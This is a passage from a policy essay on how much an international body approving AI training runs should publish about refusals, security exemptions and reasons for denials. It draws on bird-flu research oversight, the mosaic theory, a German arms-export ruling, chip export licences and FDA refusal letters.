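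Someone who reaches 39% still needs the method, the data and the skill to use them. If the register gives only the type of data, readers learn that an inspector worried about some model trained on biological sequences, which would surprise few specialists. But a shortage of chips might not stop someone who has the knowledge and data. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would finish a run of B's size in about a month, and their draft lets clusters that small stay outside monitored facilities. The refusal would stop the university but not necessarily someone willing to break the rules, so what such a person can learn from the refusal matters.

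### Lists of permitted and refused techniques

Publishing the MIRI draft's whitelist of training techniques makes sense, because applicants need to see the list to follow it, and it contains techniques the Technical Body considers acceptable. Publishing a list of refused techniques would be much more dangerous, because someone seeking a forbidden capability could try the techniques on it.

For example, the Technical Body might refuse a technique because it lets developers train models with too little computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. With another improvement that large, sixteen H100s could do in a little over three months what now takes them two years. Readers of a published list of refused techniques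 could learn where to look for such an improvement.

With a whitelist, the body doesn't need the second list. It can refuse a run because a technique is "not on the whitelist", which is true of dangerous techniques and of harmless ones that nobody has reviewed yet. If the body gave this reason in 80% of dangerous cases and 60% of harmless ones, an observer who had put the chance of danger at 5% would raise it only to about 7%. But an applicant could not easily tell whether its technique was missing because the staff had judged it dangerous, had not reviewed it yet or were protecting a competitor.

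Changes to the list are harder to publish safely. Outsiders need a dated history to check for favoritism, but that history would also show when the body suddenly removed a technique it had listed for two years. Publishing changes to the boundaries of restricted research, which the director-general can also redraw in an emergency, would create the same problem. Readers who saw an emergency change would reasonably suspect that somebody had discovered something.

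The draft might even forbid some explanations. It divides restricted research into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent and may not share. Sharing includes publishing and teaching. If the Technical Body refused a run because it involved prohibited research, a government that explained the refusal in any detail might break the ban. The rule applies to states, so the Technical Body may be free to explain. The draft also has the body's staff answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect some explanation, perhaps in private.

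They cite two American laws as precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. If the body could impose a similar order on B's university, the university could not publicly complain about unfair treatment, and researchers looking for favoritism would not know the case existed. A narrower ban could forbid anyone from describing the method while letting the university disclose that the body had refused its application and when it did so.

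### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already argued about how much dangerous research to publish. H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but by spring 2012 roughly 60% of the 602 people with reported infections had died, according to Tu, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews* reports that two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced in 2011 that they had independently created strains that could spread through the air among ferrets. Laboratories often use ferrets as stand-ins for people.

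The United States had an expert panel for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the idea for it came from a 2004 report that also listed seven types of experiment needing close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent. The list shows that experts can publish broad categories of concern without explaining how to do the experiments.

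NSABB recommended that only legitimate scientists see the sensitive details of the ferret experiments, through a secure system. Greenfieldboyce (2012) reported for NPR in February 2012 that officials were having legal difficulty creating that system, and that some researchers thought secrecy would be futile anyway. Flu researchers had paused the work in January after a public outcry, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). They planned to stop for 60 days, according to KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown*, but the pause lasted more than a year.

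In March 2012 NSABB read revised versions of the papers and dropped its request to withhold the details. HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported that the government agreed in April, and the first paper came out in May. By then the government had a policy for identifying risky research earlier. Greenfieldboyce (2012) reported that officials had flagged only ten studies for extra attention, seven of them on influenza. With so few cases, an entry reading only "influenza study, refused" would point to a handful of laboratories.

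By the time NSABB considered the papers, news reports had already revealed that two teams had made H5N1 spread among mammals, so NSABB could try to protect only the details. The argument over secrecy also drew worldwide attention to the experiments. An approving body decides before the work begins, when it may still be able to keep a dangerous idea secret. It would lose this advantage over NSABB if it published detailed applications as soon as they arrived.

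### The secret review of pathogen experiments

The US government later tried reviewing risky research before it was done. In 2014 it suspended research that could make flu viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing proposed experiments with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", roughly germs modified in ways that could help them cause a pandemic. One requirement was that no safer experiment could answer the researchers' question.

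HHS then approved two projects without telling the public. The journal *Science* first reported the approvals in early 2019, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Both were bird flu projects from the two laboratories that had started the controversy in 2011. Federal officials confirmed that the research could resume, according to ASCP's *Previously Banned Research Into Potentially Deadly Flu Virus Can Resume* (2019). Cushman (2019), in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study*, reported that the Wisconsin experiments could be the basis for an early warning system for flu pandemics, but that critics objected to the lack of transparency. After the critics attacked the secrecy in the *Washington Post*, HHS and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publicised the two projects but not the risk reviews.

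WHYY's *How much should the public be told about research into risky viruses?* reported that a third proposal was under review in January 2020 and that HHS would not describe even its general subject. If NIH funded the project, people could look it up in a public database. WHYY mentions no plan to publish refusals. That month, officials asked NSABB to recommend how to balance security with public transparency (NSABB, 2022).

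The public health experts Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, called for publishing the reviewers' names, the government's assessment of the risks and benefits, and any dissenting opinions before the researchers received funding. They accepted that HHS might leave out details that would help competing scientists, but argued that public safety should outweigh trade secrets. Inglesby made much the same demands to NSABB in *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*.

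Officials gave several reasons for secrecy. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told NPR that federal rules protected discussions before a funding decision, which prevents other scientists from stealing an idea and lets reviewers speak frankly. If reviewers thought an experiment too alarming to fund, it might also be unwise to publicise the idea. A safety official at Kawaoka's university said the review file had to describe how someone could misuse the research.

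Publishing the details of a refusal could publicise an alarming idea, which is a good reason to withhold them. There is also good reason to cut the parts of a review that describe possible misuse. Neither reason explains why HHS kept quiet about experiments it had already approved, or why it didn't name the reviewers. The Swedish grant reviewers who stayed on after a court made their scores public are mild evidence that publication need not drive reviewers away, though it might still make them less frank.

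The two sides also disagreed about publishing the results. Wolinetz expected the researchers to publish them in the normal way. Inglesby and Lipsitch were more cautious, because genetic sequences could help other laboratories recreate the virus under unknown safety conditions. They also wanted a presumption against sharing the viruses themselves. The officials were therefore keeping risk assessments secret while expecting publication of the results, which were more likely than the assessments to contain usable instructions. Judged by Bostrom's distinctions, the critics had the stronger argument.

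More recently, GAO found that HHS told federal stakeholders how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens, what the risks were and how researchers were reducing them, but did not report this more widely. Some HHS officials told GAO that they supported sharing general information about the reviews.

The rules changed again on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes biological agents more harmful in specified ways. If a project only has the potential to do this, an independent review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. The review body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It must leave out information that might compromise national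 security, the safety of research, confidential business information or people's privacy.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, calls the review body "public-facing". But an annual report falls well short of what Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted, because the government need not publish the body's assessment of each project before funding it, or at all. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would confuse people about what the government will fund. Published decisions would help show scientists how officials interpret that wording.

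The policy also counts an "information hazard" among the serious harms for which research can be banned. Officials could therefore refuse to fund an experiment because of what others might learn from it, and others might learn some of the same things from a full explanation of the refusal. Application B would probably fall outside the ban, because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern.

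### Reckless approvals and uninformed defenders

Secrecy can also make people less safe. If the body approves a reckless run in secret, nobody outside can object before it starts, and officials can hide their mistake by claiming that the information is too dangerous to release. This argument for publishing is strongest for approvals, because the danger comes mainly from work that goes ahead. An ordinary approval also reveals little about dangerous methods. Under the earlier figures, an outsider who learned that the body had not cited the specific hazard would lower a 5% estimate to about 2%. The body would still have to describe some approved projects carefully. Fouchier told NPR that he would not object to officials releasing a "coarse outline" of his plans, which would at least have let people ask questions before the experiments began.

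Keeping refusals secret can leave defenders uninformed. In B's case, vaccine developers might want to prepare, and companies that make DNA to order might want to watch for suspicious orders. Other AI developers might train a similar model without realising the danger, and under the MIRI draft a run below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

Publishing the reason helps most when likely attackers already know the idea and many defenders can act on it. A flaw in widely used software often meets both conditions once its maker has a fix ready. A new way to make a pathogen may not, because attackers might not have thought of it and a vaccine could take much longer to develop than the news takes to spread. Inglesby also pointed out that nobody can take such information back once it is online. The body can publish a withheld reason later, so waiting is usually safer when it is unsure.

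A review body will find it harder to justify keeping its reasons secret if it refuses research that would help defenders. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports an objection from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) that the 2026 policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping that research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. ASM is objecting to the ban rather than to secrecy, but if the review body turned down a useful project without publishing a reason, other scientists would have trouble showing that it had made a mistake.

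The body could give B's university the full reason and warn vaccine developers and other teams training biology models through a secure channel. NSABB wanted something similar for the bird flu papers, but officials ran into legal problems setting it up while the papers were on hold. An approving body should have its channel ready before it refuses its first dangerous run.

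## What does national security justify keeping secret?

The university behind Application B could at least hear, in private, why the body refused it. The defence ministry behind Application C wants to run a finished model continuously on 2,000 H100s, and it may not want outsiders to know that it applied. The invented file gives "national security" as the whole reason for C's exemption, but that phrase could protect four different secrets:

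- that the job exists
- who runs it
- how large it is
- what it does

The ministry's strongest case is for hiding what the job does. If C searches satellite pictures for missile launchers, an enemy who learns this can hide the launchers better. Hiding the ministry's name usually gains much less, since nobody would be surprised that armed forces use AI. A name would matter more if it revealed the job's purpose, as it would if the applicant were a unit that only breaks codes.

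An enemy could estimate the scale of C's work from the size. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If C's model has 500 billion parameters and the chips reach 20% of their rated speed, C produces about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 8,000 copies of the model running at once at 50 tokens a second each. The enemy would not know whether those copies were translating intercepted messages or planning fuel deliveries. A sudden change in size, such as a tripling during a border crisis, would probably reveal more than the size itself.

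Disclosing that the job exists usually harms the ministry less than disclosing anything else about the job, and outsiders need that fact before they can ask about anything else. Each row of the table adds one fact to the row above.

| What the register shows about C | What outsiders can do | What an enemy learns |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| An exempt job exists | Count exemptions and ask who granted them | Very little, if exemptions are common |
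| The ministry's name | Compare exemptions between states | Sometimes a hint of the purpose |
| The size | See how much computing avoids the ordinary procedure | The scale of the work, and any sudden growth |
| The purpose | Judge whether it is really defence work | What to hide or defend |

### Secrets that nobody suspects

*Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), presents a theory of government secrecy about the difference between the first two rows. It starts from an idea of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. An employee can ask what happened at her boss's closed meeting about her work only if she has heard that the meeting took place.

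Pozen calls a government secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can check or influence what the group does. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are keeping something from them and can roughly estimate what it is. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen judges how deep they are by how many people know of the secret, how varied those people are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

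If the register has no entry for C, the job is a deep secret to the public. The body could instead publish a nearly blank entry: "12 March, one exemption, national security, other fields withheld". The enemy still wouldn't know what C does, but a journalist could ask the director-general how many exemptions they had granted that year, and a legislator could demand a private briefing.

This matters because people usually have to know roughly what they are looking for before they can use their legal rights to information. A request under the American Freedom of Information Act must describe the records well enough for an agency to find them, and someone who sues needs a decision to challenge. Pozen therefore expects these rights to do little against deep secrets, and thinks officials might even make secrets deeper to avoid requests and lawsuits.

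Pozen points to Sweden, where agencies list their documents in an official register but may still refuse to release a particular one. Such a list prevents records from disappearing unnoticed. He thinks it would be useful even if only government officials could read it.

A blank entry can be too vague for readers to guess what kind of activity it conceals. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government had military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was carrying out radiation experiments on people. Similarly, readers who see only "defence work" might expect a model that studies satellite pictures, but not one that monitors their country's own citizens. The entry should therefore also state the legal basis for the exemption and whether the job is directed at people inside the country. Pozen recommends that governments disclose this sort of general information,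 such as what types of activity they carry out and under what authority, while keeping the details of each operation secret.

A blank entry reveals that a secret exists, and Pozen acknowledges that when more people know this, more of them can pool what they know and guess the rest. If the register contained only one blank entry in five years, intelligence services everywhere would try to fill it in, but if it contained forty a year, each would attract much less attention. Citizens also can't rely on blank entries to prevent abuse, because officials can use shallow secrets to hide illegal conduct too. Condon, an American law professor, thinks scholars have neglected this problem.

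### Facts that become dangerous in combination

A ministry might accept a blank entry but object to any other field, even a harmless one. Its lawyers would probably rely on the mosaic theory, which holds that separate items of little or no use on their own can become significant when combined (Pozen's definition, in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*).

Suppose the register gives C's facility and starting date. A public tender shows that the same data centre is buying a fast link to a satellite station, and a job advertisement is for analysts who read a particular foreign language. Although each fact reveals little on its own, together they suggest that the ministry is watching one country from space and began on the date in the register.

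Governments have taken this risk seriously for decades. The FBI director wrote in 1982 about a test called Operation Mosaic, in connection with seemingly innocent information released under the Freedom of Information Act, as Williams, a federal appeals judge, recalled in an opinion.

Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that hardly anyone disputes the theory as a description of how information works. People disagree when a government uses it to justify withholding something. The ten fields of a decision record form 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and an enemy can add any number of facts from elsewhere. An official can always suggest that some combination might be harmful, and outsiders can't disprove this because they don't know what else the enemy has.

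Charles Davis, a former director of a freedom-of-information centre at the University of Missouri, argued in an interview with Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything, and that more agencies were using it. Pozen, who studied the theory as a law student, argued that it is by its nature especially open to abuse, according to WNYC Studios.

The US Department of Commerce has also used such reasoning to protect commercial interests. It refused to tell a man named Lessner who held certain export licences. According to the court opinion on Justia, one of its reasons was that the names could reveal competitively significant information when combined with other available facts.

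Anyone can check some claims that a published field would reveal a secret when combined with other facts, for example that a training run's FLOP and dataset size together reveal the model's number of parameters. An approving body could require a ministry making such a claim to name the other facts, show how they combine with the field and explain what an enemy would learn that it doesn't already know. If the other facts are secret, the ministry could explain the combination to a closed auditor. If the ministry can't describe any combination, the body should publish the field.

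### The German tank case

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2014) decided which facts about secret approvals a government must disclose. In July 2011 the press reported that the government had approved the export of 200 Leopard 2 tanks to Saudi Arabia. Three opposition members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the government about the tanks and about arms for Algeria, and it refused to answer.

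German companies need the government's permission to export weapons of war. The most sensitive cases go to the Federal Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the chancellor. Its meetings are confidential, and even its rules of procedure are classified, according to a court summary, *Right of Bundestag members to be informed of exports of military equipment* (2014).

In its judgment of 21 October 2014 (case 2 BvE 5/11), the court divided the information roughly as follows.

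| Information | Must the government tell a member who asks? |
|---|---|
| That it approved a particular export | Yes, apart from exceptional cases that it must justify |
| The type and number of weapons, the buyer country, the German companies and the total volume | Yes, for approved exports |
| Pending applications and informal enquiries | No |
| Denials | No |
| Reasons, discussions and ministers' votes | No |
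| Unit prices and technical details | No |

One of the headnotes at the start of the judgment suggests that the government must confirm denials of export applications as well as approvals, and a later document from the Bundestag gives the same interpretation. But the court says in its reasons that the government need only answer that no approval exists. A member who gets that answer can't tell whether the government refused the export, is still considering it or never received an application.

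The court treated approval as the turning point because most of the dangers of disclosure have passed by then. While a deal is still under negotiation, a competitor could make a lower offer, or a third country could press Germany to stop the sale. By the time a company applies for permission, it has usually finished negotiating and often signed the contract. Publishing a denial could still insult the country that wanted the weapons, and giving the reasons might expose Germany's intelligence sources.

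Ministers also have to discuss matters such as the stability of a foreign government. The court thought they would speak less openly if they expected their remarks to become public soon afterwards. It didn't think parliament needed to know how each minister had argued, because the government as a whole answers for the decision.

The government couldn't satisfy its duty by telling a few trusted members in private. A closed committee might receive more information, including denials and reasons, but the court decided that this would not make up for shutting out the other members and the voters. Questions to the government are mainly a tool of the opposition, which can't put much pressure on the government with facts it isn't allowed to repeat. The annual report on arms exports didn't satisfy the duty either, because the government chose its content and timing and combined the individual decisions.

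If the same line applied to C, the body would disclose the ministry's name, the number of chips and the fact that it had approved the job. It could withhold the discussion and probably the purpose. The comparison is imperfect because an arms sale sends weapons to another country, whereas C may support the ministry's own operations, and exposing those could do more harm. The court also left room for exceptions to protect the state, and C might well qualify for one.

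The court evidently accepted a small mosaic risk. It protected unit prices, but the government has to disclose both the number of weapons and the total volume, which the Bundestag document describes as financial. A competitor could divide the total volume by the number of weapons to estimate the unit price. That estimate would be rough if the contract included spare parts or training, which may be why the court allowed both figures.

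A right to ask helps only people who suspect something. The three members knew what to ask because newspapers had reported the tank deal, and the government had no duty to disclose an export that nobody knew to ask about. Since June 2014, the government has had to inform the Bundestag of final export decisions within two weeks of the Federal Security Council's meeting, even if nobody asks. The German broadcaster DW criticised the court for requiring only what the government already planned to do.

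### Chip licences, weapons and patents in the United States

American law has a stronger presumption of secrecy for chips. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Under the rule reproduced on FindLaw, the government must keep information in licence applications secret unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congress and its auditors can see the records but must protect confidential material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4820*.

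In August 2025, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) introduced a yearly report to two congressional committees. The report covers applications to supply foreign organisations that are both in arms-embargoed countries, such as China, and on one of two US government lists of restricted buyers. For each application, it gives the applicant's name, the item, the buyer and its location, the estimated value, the filing date and the decision. The public may see only the aggregate statistics.

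The law firm Akin Gump notes that the committees could already have requested all this information, so the statute mainly means they no longer have to ask. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that some exporters worried someone might leak the reports, because a lawsuit afterwards couldn't repair a company's reputation.

The first report was due in August 2026. On 19 November the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published licence records for AI chip sales to China, using powers he said the export control law gave him. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called it the most detailed disclosure in that law's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Department of Commerce had approved more than 879,000.

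Critics could use the records immediately. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) listed approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals cast doubt on whether the department had seriously reviewed national security. The department replied that its rules impose significant additional security requirements on applicants.

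Other details weaken the criticism somewhat. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that some of the approved buyers joined the Pentagon list only after the department had cleared their licences. The entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping these chips to China. Readers need to know the dates and what happened after approval to judge such decisions fairly.

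It is too early to know whether the release harmed national security, but it showed that confidentiality can depend on politics. Mast released the records while the administration was under heavy pressure over its China policy, and applicants could not have predicted that. A body that announces in advance which fields it will publish would treat applicants more fairly.

The United States is more open about weapons than about chips. eCFR's *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information* also keeps arms licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of State decides otherwise. But the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to let the public see the countries, types and quantities in approved licences, unless the president finds that this would harm the national interest. An approved shipment of missiles can be less secret in this respect than an approved shipment of chips, so the danger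 of the goods can't fully explain the secrecy.

Patent secrecy orders, which can forbid inventors from publishing their own inventions, are a stricter case. The US patent office releases yearly counts of new, cancelled and active orders, but doesn't reveal what the inventions are. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. Outsiders can see whether officials are using the power more often, but can't tell whether a particular order is reasonable or whether officials treat some inventors worse than others.

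### What inspectors may pass on

International inspectors also learn governments' secrets, and governments would be unlikely to admit them without some promise of confidentiality. Under the standard agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and countries without nuclear weapons, the agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to other states. It may give specific information to its 35-member Board of Governors and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the board and the states directly concerned agree.

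Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states routinely receive one another's declarations and general reports on inspections, so each can judge whether the others are complying. The inspectorate in The Hague can publish general information if the member states approve, but it needs a state's express consent to release most details about that state. During some inspections, the host may cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers, though it must still satisfy the inspectors that it is hiding nothing illegal.

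American law also protects confidential business information that the government gathers from companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744*, the government may not release this information in response to a freedom-of-information request. CustomsMobile's *§ 6744. Confidentiality of information* lists exceptions that allow disclosure to the inspectorate and to Congress, for law enforcement, and in the national interest.

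The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of about fifty governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. When a member denies an export on certain grounds, it notifies the others, and they are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This prevents a buyer from going from country to country until one agrees. The members keep the notices among themselves.

National bodies that approved AI workloads might want a similar system, so that B's university couldn't move its biology model to another country. But a mistaken or biased refusal would then spread, and the university might not know why every country had turned it down.

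In these arrangements, governments learn much more than their citizens. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. If the American defence department filed C, the Chinese government would learn whatever the Technical Body knew, even if the American public learned nothing.

The usual argument for secrecy is much weaker when a ministry's main rival already knows C's size, because publishing the figure wouldn't give that rival anything new. The ministry could still worry about other countries or terrorists, and lighter checks on military sites may mean that even the rival doesn't know what C does. For each field, the body could ask the ministry which of its enemies don't already have the information and what they could do with it.

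The two governments might also prefer silence for reasons that have little to do with security. If either exposed the other's exemptions, it would risk having its own exposed in return, so each might protect the other from criticism at home.

### When exempt jobs outgrow the register

C received its answer in two days, while A, an ordinary commercial application, waited twenty. If exemptions are fast and private, AI companies have good reason to run their work under defence contracts, and ministries may welcome the extra computing power. An exemption meant for a few sensitive jobs could become routine.

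Readers of the register might not notice exempt jobs overtaking ordinary ones, because the register would still show growth. Suppose ordinary jobs use 90 units of computing in the first year and exempt jobs use 10. Ordinary use then grows by 20% a year, while exempt use doubles each year. After five years, the ordinary jobs in the register would use 224 units, and exempt jobs would use 320, or 59% of the total.

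The body could publish the exempt share, the percentage of all approved computing that goes to jobs with secret entries. *Secret Law* (2018), an article about laws that governments keep from the public, similarly proposes that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law.

The United States already publishes some totals. Since 2007 it has disclosed its overall yearly spending on national intelligence, but not how most of it is divided. Pozen does not consider the intelligence budget an especially deep secret, since everyone knows it exists and members of Congress can read it. The government also publishes overall statistics on foreign-intelligence surveillance orders, while four congressional committees receive the special court's significant legal interpretations.

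Suppose the ordinary jobs in the register use an average of 48,000 H100s during one quarter, and the body announces that the exempt share of approved computing was 4%. Readers would know that the register covers almost all approved computing. They wouldn't know how many exempt jobs there were, which states ran them, or whether their purposes were legitimate. They also couldn't conclude that the exempt work was unimportant, because that 4% could include the most dangerous job.

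An enemy could turn the share into a number of chips. If R is the computing used by ordinary jobs and s is the exempt share, the exempt jobs use

R × s ÷ (1 − s)

With these figures, exempt jobs use 48,000 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96 = 2,000 chips. If C is the only exempt job, the body has published C's exact size. If the share rises to 12% in the next quarter while ordinary use stays the same, exempt jobs are using about 6,500 chips, and an enemy would know that somebody had added roughly 4,500. That could be a useful warning during a border crisis. A ministry could prove this mosaic claim with simple arithmetic.

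The figure is much safer when many jobs contribute to it. If thirty exempt jobs from eight countries made up the 2,000 chips, nobody could work out the size of any one job from the total. However, a single total can't show whether the body grants exemptions mostly to Council members. Publishing a separate share for each state would tell outsiders more about favoritism, but it would expose a state that had only one exempt job.

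The body also has to count all computing, including what is exempt. If the director-general exempts all military inference as a class, there may be no individual decisions to add up, so the body should calculate the exempt share from the chips that operators declare. An undeclared military cluster would be missing from both the exempt and overall totals, which would make the published share misleadingly low. Forethought's warning that a small group could keep the strongest AI systems for itself applies most directly to computing that nobody has counted.

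## Should the reasons for denials be published?

Even with an accurate count of exempt and denied jobs, readers would not know why the body refused a particular one. The body has to decide separately what to tell the applicant about a denial and what to tell everyone else.

The applicant has a stronger claim to the reasons than the public does. It has paid for staff, data and perhaps rented chips, and without the reasons it can't correct its application or show that the inspectors made a mistake. Under the MIRI draft, a state reports the training run on the company's behalf, so the Technical Body might give its reasons only to the state, and the company would learn only what its government passed on. Sending the reasons to both would be fairer. But if staff refused a method because a rival's confidential results showed that it was dangerous, they could hardly give the applicant those results.

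The public needs the reasons for denials mainly so that it can check the body's work, and less detail may be enough for that. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave companies detailed reasons for rejecting their drugs and usually told the public nothing. It has recently tried publishing those reasons, and its experience is much of the evidence on this question.

### One denial at four levels of detail

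The MIRI draft allows staff to deny a training run if they don't get enough access to its data. Suppose a company asks to train a language model on 2 trillion tokens. It lets staff read 1.7 trillion of them but withholds the other 300 billion, which come from hospital records that its contract with the hospitals forbids it to show outsiders. The staff deny the application. The table shows how the register could present this case, Application D.

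| Level | What the register shows | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | "Denied" | Whether some groups get more denials than others |
| Reason code | "Denied: insufficient access to data" | Whether staff use this ground more often against some groups, and whether the company's own account is roughly true |
| Criterion with finding | "Staff must be able to read all training data. The applicant gave access to 85% and withheld one licensed dataset." | Whether staff approved anyone who gave similar or less access, and whether the applicant disputes the figure |
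| Full reasons | The above, plus each request for access, the applicant's offers, why staff rejected them, and any disagreement among reviewers | Whether the reasoning makes sense, and whether staff offered other applicants a way round the problem |

The difference between the second and third levels matters here because Scher and colleagues' draft requires supervised access to "all data" but lets the Technical Body decide whether to deny a run that falls short. Staff could refuse D for giving access to 85% of its data and approve a company from a Council state that gave access to 70%. The code on D's entry would still be accurate, and nobody reading it would see the unequal treatment.

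A finding on D's entry would reveal the problem only if the other company's entry also had one. The body should therefore record how much of the data its staff could read for every application, including those it approves. Outsiders could then use that figure when pairing similar cases.

Full reasons would let outsiders judge things a percentage can't capture. For example, D's company might have offered to let staff search the hospital records without reading them, and staff might have accepted the same offer from someone else. But full reasons would probably also name the hospitals, describe the data and explain how the company protects it. For this ground, the third level offers most of the benefit and leaves out most of the secrets. For a biology model like B, even the finding could disclose a hazard, so the body might have to publish only a broad code.

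### What readers gain from reasons

Drug regulators face the same questions about consistency. When the FDA began publishing its refusals, PharmTech (2025) quoted an observer who warned that this would expose the agency to accusations of not applying its standards in "an even-handed manner". Although that is a drawback for an agency worried about criticism, it is the main reason to publish for anyone trying to detect favoritism.

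Published reasons also help later applicants. A developer who read D's entry would know to negotiate access for inspectors before signing a contract for hospital data. The FDA's letters give much more advice than this, often recommending what a company should do to win approval. Kroetsch (2026), in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, argues that this advice could speed up drug development and prevent failed trials. There is some risk that applicants will learn the minimum that staff will accept. If the register showed that staff had approved several runs at 95% access, a dishonest developer would know how much data it could probably hide.

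The third benefit of publishing reasons is that outsiders can check what applicants say about a denial. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, measured how much companies leave out. As FDA staff, they could read the agency's confidential refusals, called complete response letters. They studied all 61 applications that received their first such letter from FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. According to Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics, which are medicines made from living things. The researchers split each letter and any matching press release into separate statements, then checked which of FDA's reasons the company had made public.

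Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the press releases reflected only 93 of FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, notes that in 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release contained nothing from the letter. The public therefore learned none of the reasons from press releases for 24 of the 61 applications.

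The overall percentage exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the letters gave about eleven reasons each and nobody would expect a press release to list them all. More worryingly, companies often left out the important ones. According to Pharmacy Times (2025), when the FDA called for a new clinical trial, only 19 companies (59%) said so. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one company mentioned this.

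A later FDA study is closer to D's situation. The agency sometimes refuses even to review an application, for instance because evidence is missing. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 35 of the 644 reasons for them. FDA staff carried out both studies and may have wanted to show that their agency's account was better than the companies'. But the counts are simple, and bias in matching the companies' statements to the agency's could not explain gaps this large.

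Developers refused permission to train a model would have similar reasons to leave things out. D's company might tell investors that regulators had asked for "further documentation", or complain that foreign inspectors were protecting its competitors. A published finding of 85% access would let readers check either story and protect the inspectors from a false complaint.

### The regulator that began publishing its refusals

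FDA's transparency task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, long before the agency did so. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication when he took office but then decided against it. According to Life Science Leader, he later explained that FDA did not have enough people to redact the letters, and that industry's objections had never been the obstacle.

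In July 2025 FDA posted about 200 letters for drugs that it had since approved. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) pointed out that most of these letters were already public, so the release changed less than it seemed to. The larger change came that September, when FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future refusals promptly. It removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information but keeps the companies' names. The published letters can include the specific problems that FDA found with a drug's safety or effectiveness.

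Some companies objected strongly. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, the firm had studied 127 letters about unapproved applications, and at least 36 revealed an application that had not been public. In almost half of the letters, FDA had redacted nothing substantive about the deficiencies, and the firm thought four letters exposed highly sensitive clinical details. It argued that competitors could now avoid mistakes that another company had spent many months and a lot of money discovering.

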